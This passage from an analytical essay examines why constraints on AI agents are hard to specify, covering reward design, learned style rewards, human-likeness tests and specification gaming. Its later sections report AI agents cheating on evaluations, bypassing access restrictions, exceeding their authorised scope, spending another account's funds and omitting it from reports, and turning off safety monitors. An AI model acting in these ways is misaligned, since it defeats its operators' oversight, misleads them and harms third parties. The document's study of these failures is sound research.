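minimise J(π, C) over all policies π, subject to J(π, R) ≥ 0.8 · V_max

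V_max is the best score an agent reaches when trained without a behavioural cost. The designer now specifies how much of this score she would give up to reduce shaking, instead of how much shaking is acceptable. But she first has to train an unconstrained agent to find V_max.

In practice, the method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that depends on how well the agent is doing:

Λ = W · sigmoid((V_avg − 0.8 · V_max) / h)

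V_avg is the average score over the last ten episodes, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If V_max is 50, the floor is 40. While the agent averages 20, the weight is close to zero, and the agent learns the game with almost no penalty for shaking. When it averages 40, the weight is W/2, half its maximum, and it keeps rising as the score improves. The designer chooses W and a second parameter, h, which sets how abruptly the weight changes.

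Ho and colleagues first tried this in Banana Collector, where an agent gains a point for each yellow banana and loses one for each blue banana. They trained each kind of agent three times. Agents with no behavioural cost scored highest but shook and spun a lot. Agents with a fixed weight of 1 on the cost scored worst. The shaking cost dominated the sum, so these agents almost stopped shaking but by the end of training spun about as much as agents with no cost. Agents with the adaptive weight scored only slightly below those with no cost, shook much less and hardly spun.

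The results in four games from DeepMind's DMLab-30 collection were more mixed. In two of them, one about collecting objects and one about keys and doors, the adaptive agents matched the unpenalised ones with almost no shaking or spinning. In a laser-tag game, the unpenalised agents lost most of these habits through training alone. In the fourth game, the agent had to turn and look around to find a hidden platform. Whenever its score rose, the penalty's weight rose too and discouraged searching, so the score fell again. The adaptive agents did worse in this game than the unpenalised ones, but better than those with a fixed weight.

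Eight people also played a total of 80 games of Banana Collector, and all the agents outscored them. Ho and colleagues report in their results that one adaptive version shook at a level comparable to people and spun nearly the same amount, but their introduction says that the agents spun slightly more than people and shook less. The comparison covers only these two habits, which the agents were trained to avoid, and nobody watched the games to judge whether the play looked human.

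### What the list leaves out

An agent can incur no cost for shaking or spinning and still behave oddly. It might turn almost a full circle to the left and then back again, which never completes a spin and involves few reversals. It might also aim perfectly, react within a single frame, or walk into a wall for a minute. Ho and colleagues took their approach from Fujii and colleagues (2013), whose longer list of constraints for a Mario-playing agent included errors in perception, delays in seeing and moving, fatigue, and a balance between repetition and novelty. Ho and colleagues left most of these out for simplicity, and note that some of the methods need information from inside the game.

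A penalty on shaking can also only reduce it. People shake now and then, so an agent that never shakes has the lowest possible cost but still differs from them.

A list that works for one task also may not suit another. Speed was the obvious problem in StarCraft, but it was rated least influential in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), where 21 people judged how human a robot's handwriting movements looked and then rated on a five-point scale how much each factor had influenced them. The positioning of the strokes averaged 3.71, their sequence 3.57, the force applied 3.52 and speed 2.81. The ratings varied widely between people, and people's accounts of their own judgments can be wrong, as Polanyi argued.

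### A reward learned from recordings

Animators faced the same problem earlier. They tried rewarding simulated characters for symmetry, stability and low effort, but these rules don't suit every movement and need rebalancing for each task. Another method rewards a character for staying close to a recorded movement, pose by pose. The result looks realistic, but somebody has to define the distance between two poses. With many recordings, the system also needs a planner to pick which one to follow at each moment.

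Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors, which avoid both requirements. The designer writes a simple reward for the task, such as reaching a target, and supplies recordings of the style in which the character should move. A discriminator then learns to tell the recorded movements from the character's own. It is a neural network that takes two consecutive states, s and s′, and gives them a score D. Training the discriminator means minimising

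E_recorded[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_agent[(D(s, s′) + 1)²]

so it learns to give scores near 1 to recorded movements and near −1 to the agent's. A further term keeps D from changing steeply around the recorded examples. Peng and colleagues found that without this term performance fluctuated widely and the finished movements had visible flaws.

The score becomes a style reward between 0 and 1:

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²]

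The agent trains on the weighted sum w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style, and Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for every task. After each batch of attempts, the program trains the discriminator on the agent's latest movements and the agent on the resulting rewards. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences.

To see what this rewards, suppose a movement makes up a share p of the recordings and a share q of the agent's movements. If we ignore the extra term, the discriminator minimises p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)², which gives D = (p − q)/(p + q).

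| How often the movement occurs | Score D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as often in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the agent's behaviour | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only in the agent's behaviour | −1 | 0 |

The agent earns less reward for a movement if it overuses that movement. This adjustment, which is impossible with a fixed reward for each step, would let an agent learn a mixture such as 70% left turns and 30% right. In practice, agents trained with this method often don't learn such a mixture. Peng and colleagues warn that an agent given a large and varied set of recordings tends to imitate only a few of them.

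The method nevertheless produced a wide range of behaviour from little instruction. One simulated humanoid learned from 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight actors, and its task reward specified only a direction and a speed. It walked at about 1 metre a second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had programmed the changes of gait. Another character, given separate clips of walking and punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it. A character also learned to shamble like a zombie from a single 18-second clip.

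The older pose-by-pose method usually copied a single recording more accurately than adversarial motion priors did. It had the lower average error in 18 of 20 movements, all except a spin and a side-flip. For walking, the error was 1.8 centimetres with the older method and 3 centimetres with adversarial motion priors.

Some failures resemble those of hand-written rewards. A character that should have learned a front flip shuffled forwards instead, which kept it from falling. Peng and colleagues also chose by hand what the discriminator receives, including the speed of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the speeds, a character that should have rolled along the ground tended to lie in a fixed pose. The designer no longer has to define natural movement, but still has to choose the measurements used to recognize it.

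### Four and a half seconds of a German Shepherd

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, tested the method on a four-legged robot, for which engineers normally write long reward functions. They compared it with another research team's reward function, which had two terms for moving at the commanded speed and 13 for style. The style terms penalised things like bouncing, tilting, jerky commands, high torque and collisions, and most were there to stop behaviour that emerges when the reward is too simple. Their weights ranged in size from 10 down to 0.00000025.

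Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 terms with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They first converted the dog's movements to the robot's proportions. They weighted style at 0.65 and the task at 0.35. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor and covered about 4.2 years of simulated experience.

They then commanded the simulated robot to move at four speeds between 0.4 and 1.6 metres a second. They also estimated its cost of transport, which is the power it uses divided by the product of its weight and speed.

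| Reward | Average error in speed (m/s) | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.02 | 5.18 to 14.03 |
| Speed and 13 hand-written style terms | 0.06 | 1.37 to 1.54 |
| Speed and learned style | 0.06 | 0.93 to 1.12 |

The robot trained with no style reward followed its commands best, but it moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. Escontrela and colleagues judged this too dangerous to try on the real robot. The robot trained with the learned style reward kept to the commanded speeds about as well as the one trained with the hand-written reward, and used 21% to 32% less energy per distance travelled. With the learned reward, the real robot also switched from pacing to cantering as the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres a second. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy savings to the style learned from dogs,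 which evolved to move efficiently.

This is good evidence that a few seconds of recording can replace a laboriously tuned part of a reward. However, the experiment compares the method with only one hand-written reward, and engineers who cared mainly about energy could have increased that reward's torque penalty. The experiment measured speed and energy, but nobody rated how much the robot moved like a dog.

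### Hammers and humanoids

Later work has applied the method to robot arms and humanoids. In *Manipulate as Human*, Ma, Tian and Gao (2025) taught an arm to hammer a nail. A person first swings the hammer back to build up energy, while a robot with an ordinary reward tends to put the hammer over the nail and push down. Ma and colleagues consider the backswing hard to write as a constraint in an objective. They recorded five clips of two people hammering, each under a second long, and trained a discriminator on the movements of the arm and the tool.

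In simulation, Ma and colleagues measured likeness by the Fréchet distance between the robot's path and a person's. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let two walkers, one on each path, reach the end without turning back. Over ten trials per method, the distance averaged 0.29 with the learned style, 0.88 for a planned path and 1.36 for reinforcement learning without the recordings. The learned style also delivered about 69% more impulse to the nail, on average, than reinforcement learning without the recordings, so copying the backswing helped with the task as well as making the motion look more human. They also ran the policy on a real arm but gave no measurements or human ratings for it.

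In *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to walk and to get up after a fall, with a separate discriminator for each skill. Their robot stood up more smoothly than an earlier system that used no human recordings. It folded its legs and pushed off with its arms, and its hip and knee had fewer sudden changes in acceleration. The two systems' training also differed in other ways, so the recordings may not account for all of the improvement.

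Zhao and colleagues still wrote long rewards by hand, with 21 terms for walking and 24 for recovery. They label seven of the recovery terms as style, such as a penalty for feet too far apart. Many of the others limit torque, joint speed or collisions. These terms probably remain in part because recordings of people contain little information about what a particular robot's motors can withstand.

| Study | Recordings | Weights still set by hand |
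|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 0.45 to 434 seconds per data set | Task 0.5, style 0.5 |
| Escontrela and colleagues | 4.5 seconds of a dog | Task 0.35, style 0.65 |
| Ma and colleagues | Five clips of under a second | Task 0.6, style 0.4, and within the task 100,000 for force and 1 for distance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Motion capture of people walking and getting up | 45 hand-written terms, plus style at 5 for walking and 50 for getting up |

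Someone has to choose how much weight the learned part of the reward gets. None of these studies derives that weight from data, and the tenfold difference between walking and getting up suggests that a value chosen for one task can't simply be reused for another.

### Good movement and good conduct

A robot could cut to the front of a queue with a natural gait and still receive the full style reward. The discriminator in *AMP* receives the state of the character's own body at two consecutive moments, and the one for the humanoid receives joint positions at five. Neither receives the positions of other people, so neither can detect that the robot has cut in.

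An engineer could extend the method to include other people's positions and longer stretches of time, and could record real queues, but learning courtesy this way would be much harder than learning a gait. A few seconds of recording can be enough for a gait because a walking cycle repeats every second or so. Courtesy depends on who is nearby, what they are doing and what they expect, and a recording of one queue covers very few of the possible combinations.

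The discriminator also penalizes behavior that is missing from the recordings, whether people avoid it on principle or just didn't do it that day. Peng and colleagues trained one character only on clips of walking and then commanded speeds that required running. Running was not forbidden, but the character kept walking and missed the faster targets. It scored 0.46 out of a possible 1 on the task, compared with 0.90 for the character that had also learned from clips of running and jogging.

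### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

Experiments with board games come closer to social behaviour, because the recorded choices affect other players. Diplomacy is a game of alliances and betrayals on a map of Europe. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

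A program can learn to play like people by imitating records of their games, but it tends to play worse than they do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports this for chess and Go as well as Diplomacy. A program that learns by playing against itself becomes strong, but people may find its style hard to understand or cooperate with.

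Jacob and colleagues combined the two. They first trained a model τ to imitate human moves, and then had the program search for good moves while staying close to τ. In the version for Diplomacy, each player looks for the policy π that makes

expected result − λ · KL(π‖τ)

as large as possible. This is the trade-off between reward and divergence described earlier, with λ as the price of departing from human play. Because the best move depends on what the others do, the program repeatedly simulates the choices of all players and shifts each one's probabilities towards moves that would have done better, less the penalty for being unusual.

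In chess and Go, adding this kind of search to imitation made the program stronger and more accurate at predicting human moves. In Diplomacy, the new program was substantially stronger than imitation alone and predicted human moves just as accurately. Search is meant to find better moves rather than typical ones, but it plausibly improved prediction in chess and Go because people look ahead too, and a program that only copies their moves misses threats they saw.

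These results show that human-likeness and strength need not conflict, at least near the level of the recorded players. They also provide a measure of human-likeness that no designer had to invent. However, the measure only scores a program on whether it picks the most likely human move each time, and does not test whether a whole game looks human or whether the program stays loyal to an ally. A program that betrayed its allies exactly when typical players do would score very well. The setting is also unusually convenient, because the rules define every legal move and every game has a clear outcome.

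### Asking people whether it looks human

The most direct test is to show people an agent's behaviour and ask whether a human produced it. Researchers had used this test for the shooting game Unreal Tournament and for Mario before Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) adapted it, in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, to agents that navigate a 3D game. They regard a well-designed test as strong evidence of whether people see behaviour as human-like. But every version of an agent needs new judgments, which is extremely costly when a design goes through many rounds.

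Devlin and colleagues therefore proposed automated judges, models that learn to score human-likeness from examples. Such a judge can replace the panel only if its scores match people's judgments on the comparisons that designers make. Designers more often need to know which of two imperfect agents people would find more human than to separate recordings of people from recordings of agents. Separating recordings is easier because the right answers are known, but a model could do it well by relying on a detail that no person would notice. If the judge also serves as the reward, it is no longer an independent test, because the agent will learn to exploit its mistakes.

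*Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) compared the ratings of a recent automated judge with those of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that can interpret video, rated generated clips of a robot dog for naturalness, consistency of the robot's body and match to the instructions. Human evaluators rated 20 sets of clips on the same three qualities. For each quality, the model's ranking of the three generation methods matched the humans' ranking, and the paper concludes that the automated ratings are a reliable proxy for human perception in this setting. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways and the same method could easily do best on all three qualities. "Natural" here also meant fluid and physically plausible, which is much less than human-like.

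In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of online assessments and found that people could not reliably tell videos of their navigating agent from videos of a person, although they could with the comparison agents. Ho and colleagues describe this agent as a product of reward shaping, so its success is evidence for hand-written rewards. For a narrow task such as walking to a destination, a person who studies which behaviours make agents look artificial may be able to correct enough of them by hand for an agent to pass as human. The test provides little evidence of how the same agent would behave in a fight or a crowd.

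Ratings of a behaviour can also depend on the character that displays it. In *Reality Check* (2026), people rated the gestures of animated speakers, and how the motions compared depended partly on which character displayed them. The motion had a larger effect than the character, but a designer who changes a character's appearance can't assume that the old ratings still hold.

Real human movement doesn't always get the best rating either. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people rated videos of a simulated humanoid robot gesturing as it spoke. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, gestures from the paper's model averaged 3.45, while recorded human gestures converted to the robot's body averaged 2.67. Converting the movements may have spoiled them, or people may expect something different from a robot. Either way, this matters for methods that learn from recordings, because the discriminator would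 have treated the lower-rated gestures as the standard to match.

An agent can also look human and still behave badly. The people who judged the handwriting robot agreed more strongly that they preferred human-like behaviour (3.76 out of 5) than that such behaviour made them trust the robot (3.24). Tests of human likeness cannot penalise common human faults. For example, a judge asked which of two videos shows a human driver might well choose the one in which the driver tailgates.

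## Cases in which a violation was noticed only in the agent's behaviour

Researchers who measured shaking or hunger knew in advance what could go wrong. In many other projects, the designers learned of a violation only by looking at what the trained agent did. Most of the famous cases are examples of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the written objective while defeating its purpose. Others look similar but have a different cause, so it helps to sort violations by what failed:

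- Missing rule: nothing in the written objective or instructions excluded the behaviour, usually because nobody had thought of it.
- Ignored rule: a clear rule covered the behaviour, and the agent broke it.
- Faulty set-up: a simulator, test or barrier did not work as its designers assumed.

A violation is direct evidence that constraints are hard to write only when it happened because a rule was missing. Better wording can't help much when the rule was already clear, and a bug in a simulator can make even a well-written objective fail.

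### A boat race and a Lego brick

Most players of the video game CoastRunners would say that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, but the score counts the targets that a player hits along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent on this score, assuming that it reflected the aim of the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

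Anyone who read only the scores would have seen an agent that beat people at a racing game. The failure showed only in the boat's route, which made it obvious that the reward should have depended on progress towards the finish. A program that can read the boat's position could compute this in a few lines, so the hard part was noticing that the requirement had to be stated. OpenAI had also taken the score from the game instead of writing its own, so the case is better evidence of the risk of trusting a convenient proxy than of how skilled people are at writing rewards.

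Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wrote their own reward to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The goal was easy to state exactly: a reward of 1 when the first brick sits on the second and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm almost never stacks bricks by accident, so this reward gave it very little to learn from. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress, such as 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table.

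During design, one version of these rewards used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which a flip brings to the top. In their view, a fuller objective would also have included two short, easily forgotten conditions: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick.

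Popov and colleagues show two more unexpected behaviours in the same video as the flip. Sometimes the arm gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In another case it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. All these faults were in the written reward, although measuring from the wrong point is closer to a programming slip than to a missing rule.

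The faults were also confined to the rewards for partial progress. When the researchers started each attempt somewhere along a successful run, the arm learned the whole task from the plain 0-or-1 reward. A person or an already trained controller must supply the successful runs. Where that is possible, a designer can avoid some loopholes by leaving out rewards for partial progress.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites earlier research in which a simulated game of hide-and-seek had an even simpler omission. There was no penalty for leaving the play area, so the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. Most children would call that cheating without having heard a rule against it. Here too, a programmer could add the missing rule in one line.

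### Why the designers did not see it coming

A designer who reads through a reward checks it against the behaviours that come to mind. For the brick, she would picture an arm that lifts it, drops it or misses it, and the formula gives a sensible score in each case. During training, the agent can also try behaviours she didn't picture. Popov and colleagues needed up to 10 million steps to train an agent on the full task, which is about 67,000 attempts of 150 steps each.

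Training can make a rare behaviour common, so a loophole that was very hard to notice beforehand can become obvious. Suppose that one random attempt in 10,000 flips the brick. An engineer who watches 20 attempts by an untrained arm has a 0.2% chance of seeing a flip. In 67,000 training attempts, chance alone would produce about seven flips, and the reward for each one makes another more likely. By the end of training, the arm may flip the brick almost every time, and the engineer will see the fault in the first video.

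Designers also can't test for failures they haven't thought of, which is why near-collisions passed He and Dragan's seven tests for bad driving. Krakovna and colleagues trace some failures to false assumptions about the agent's surroundings, most of which are probably "details that simply never occurred to the designer". In one of their examples, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator wrongly allowed. Although this was a faulty set-up rather than a missing rule, the designers still couldn't have tested for it without first thinking of it.

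A designer could instead have a program search for behaviour that scores well, then examine the results. Reinforcement learning already does this search, so the most thorough way to inspect a reward is usually to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. This is low-risk when the agent is a boat in a video game. A car has to be trained in a simulator, and a simulator without cyclists will not show that the reward doesn't account for them.

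### Violations that appear abruptly

Watching one agent may also reveal little about a more capable one trained on the same reward. To study this, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a motorway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each one they also defined a "true" reward, which the agents never received. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured both rewards.

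| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of journey time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No |
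| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Uses medical risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

The clearest case involves agents controlling cars that join a motorway from a slip road. Drivers want short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks learned to join the traffic and slowed it only slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined.

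Suppose that 19 cars and one joining car would all end up driving at 25 metres a second. If the joining car stays stopped on the slip road, its passenger never arrives, but the other 19 cars can drive at 27, and the average over all 20 rises to 25.65.

An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts that such a proxy eventually does harm, but not that the harm appears suddenly. Comparing the proxy reward with the true reward would not have given reliable warning either, because Pan and colleagues found that the two usually had a strong positive correlation, even in trained agents that did badly by the true reward. Only the average-speed reward at the junction was negatively correlated with the true reward.

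Training time mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically, by measuring how far an agent's choices differed from those of an agent that people had checked. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Across five sets of agents, the three detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one set.

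The experiment shows that violations can appear abruptly, but not how often real designers would face this, because the researchers chose the faults. They also chose what counted as the true reward. In the insulin task, agents with larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. These agents count as failures only because the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, and a doctor might well prefer the "faulty" reward.

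One violation in an experiment on faulty rewards was unplanned. Some Riverraid agents exploited a bug in the set-up that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

### Agents that break rules written in words

Many recent cases involve agents built on large language models. Users can state limits for these agents in ordinary language, such as where to post a result, without turning them into a cost function. Clear limits of this kind should be enough if writing code were the only obstacle.

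METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the cheating made the estimate almost meaningless.

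| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. This definition covers both faulty set-ups and ignored rules, so a high cheating rate is not evidence that rules are hard to write. METR adds that the rate can depend on the exact wording of the instructions, so some rules may also have been unclear. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's own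 documentation for the model also acknowledges instances of cheating.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that broke a very short rule. OpenAI had told the model, which was designed to work alone for long periods, to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions asked participants to submit results on the website GitHub. It followed those instructions and bypassed restrictions on outside access to submit its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method.

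OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company observed it during limited, monitored use by its own staff, paused access to the model, and used the failures to build new tests. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The main failure here was that the agent ignored a rule. "Only to Slack" is clear, and an employee would know that it overrides the general instructions on a website. Even if a rule about which instruction takes priority was missing, that would not excuse bypassing the access restrictions. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained them to remember instead of rewording the instructions, and this helped them stay within their limits.

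OpenAI's earlier controls judged one action at a time, and some sequences of steps that each looked acceptable led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its new monitoring system therefore reviews the whole trajectory. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. A cost function C(s, a) has the same weakness as the earlier controls unless the state records enough of what the agent has already done.

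### A model that did not stay within its task

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do and did not always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In this case, testing revealed the problem before the public could use the model.

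This case probably includes some missing rules as well as ignored ones, but Jain's description does not separate them. An agent that fails to ask for permission when it should has ignored a rule. But "stay within the task" is also a requirement like "don't drive aggressively", because nobody can list every step that a task does or does not authorise. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult work, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult. Roy and colleagues had to find a similar balance when they set the penalty for lava.

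By OpenAI's own measurements, more capable models did not always break more limits, so the pattern is less regular than in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The company had reported that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but this improvement did not carry over to the next version, which was worse.

OpenAI had a separate incident on 20 September with a research model in training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent should have been working offline but reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The limit was simple to state, but the barrier enforcing it had a gap, so the fault was at least partly in the set-up.

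### Disclosures in late 2026

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a cryptocurrency prototype needed test currency, which has no monetary value. It spent currency from an account that was not its own and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September, three months later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

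The task may have lacked a rule about other people's accounts, much as the worker's contract did not mention the vase. But the agent did not simply lack the norm. In its written reasoning, it considered whether spending the money was ethical and decided that it was fine because the funds were effectively abandoned. In OpenAI's words, a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". A written rule might have left less room for that judgment.

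Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* collects similar cases that Anthropic, another AI developer, has disclosed. In July, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing. The case became public in October. A designer could leave out the rule "Do not send false information to real institutions" because it seems too obvious to write down.

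In another test, Anthropic asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. The model exceeded its instructions, which covered only the practice form, but the problem began with a faulty set-up. Instructions for what to do if the practice form was unavailable might have prevented the violation. A violation can have several causes, and a designer who fixes only one may see it again.

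A rule can also be missing an exception. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that an agent took an instruction not to send workplace chat messages as permission to turn off safety alerts too. OpenAI had not established whether its agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. If they were following instructions too zealously, the missing exception for safety alerts is an example of McCarthy's problem of endless qualifications.

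TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a company that asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The instructions directed the assistant to a file containing an access token, but the file also held passwords for other systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Nobody had told it to take only the token. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, the security firm that found the incident, said that controls "only ever cover the cases someone foresaw". NordLayer has a commercial interest in such findings, but it is easy to understand how that instruction was left out. Storing the passwords elsewhere would have been more reliable than adding it.

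### Why the cases give no rate

People write up agents that surprise them and rarely write an article about a reward that worked at the first attempt, so the published examples don't show how often specification gaming happens. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples from existing lists and from contributors, but nobody had counted how many agents researchers had trained. Sixty examples would be 1% of 6,000 agents but 0.001% of 6 million. Even in Pan and colleagues' experiment, where every reward was faulty by design, larger networks scored no worse than smaller ones on the true reward in four of nine cases.

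Collections of cases also omit violations that nobody has discovered. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. METR regards open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because it suggests that monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the number of reported cases could therefore mean that agents commit fewer violations or that observers detect a smaller share of them.

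The number of reported incidents also depends on what companies choose to disclose. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes how six new incidents led OpenAI to update its reporting framework in September 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report. The many disclosures of late 2026 may therefore partly reflect new reporting habits, and a company with few published incidents may just be publishing less.

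A team at Texas A&M University turned reported accidents with AI agents into 108 offline tests, each paired with a matching version without the suspected cause. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, reports that the original harm recurred in 96 of the tests, though some required older or weaker models or an adjusted test. Among five leading current models, the highest rate of repeated mistakes was about 30%.

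In the 62 tests without an attacker, the agents did harm by overlooking ordinary hazards, such as a production database that the test system also used, or a payment in a different unit. The researchers grouped 72 harmful cases by cause. In the largest group, with 23 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target. In the next largest, with 21, it could take a serious step without confirmation or an upper limit. Repeating a rule such as "do not change this" in the user's instructions did not prevent most of the harm. For these accidents, requiring confirmation or capping payments may help more than clearer wording, and both rules are easy to write. The 30% figure is not a rate for everyday use, because the researchers built every test from a reported accident.

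## Experiments that learn constraints from demonstrations and feedback

If people can recognise behaviour that they can't describe in code, a constraint learned from their judgments should work better than one an engineer writes. Experiments on gait gave this idea some support, using discriminators trained on recordings. To learn rules about what an agent must not do, researchers have tried using comparisons between video clips, recordings of an expert who follows the rules, and labels that mark behaviour as safe or unsafe.

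### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a reward function. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to score each step so that the clips' total scores predicted the person's choices. The agent trained on those scores while the person continued to compare clips.

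If the network gives the two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that she prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players. Totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that a person prefers the behaviour with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 71%. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Comparisons alone can therefore rank behaviours without showing which ones are acceptable, as a constraint must.

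Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a two-hour attempt to write a reward function for the same trick. The function multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum that included the robot's height, its backward speed and a measure of motor effort. The robot did flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the backflip learned from comparisons.

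This directly compares recognising a good backflip with writing a reward for one, but it is little more than an anecdote, with only one trick and one attempt at a written reward. The researchers who invented the method also gave the feedback, and OpenAI mentions no independent judges of elegance. The hour does not include the work of building the learning system. The written reward also worked, so the backflip is not an example of a behaviour that people cannot write a reward for.

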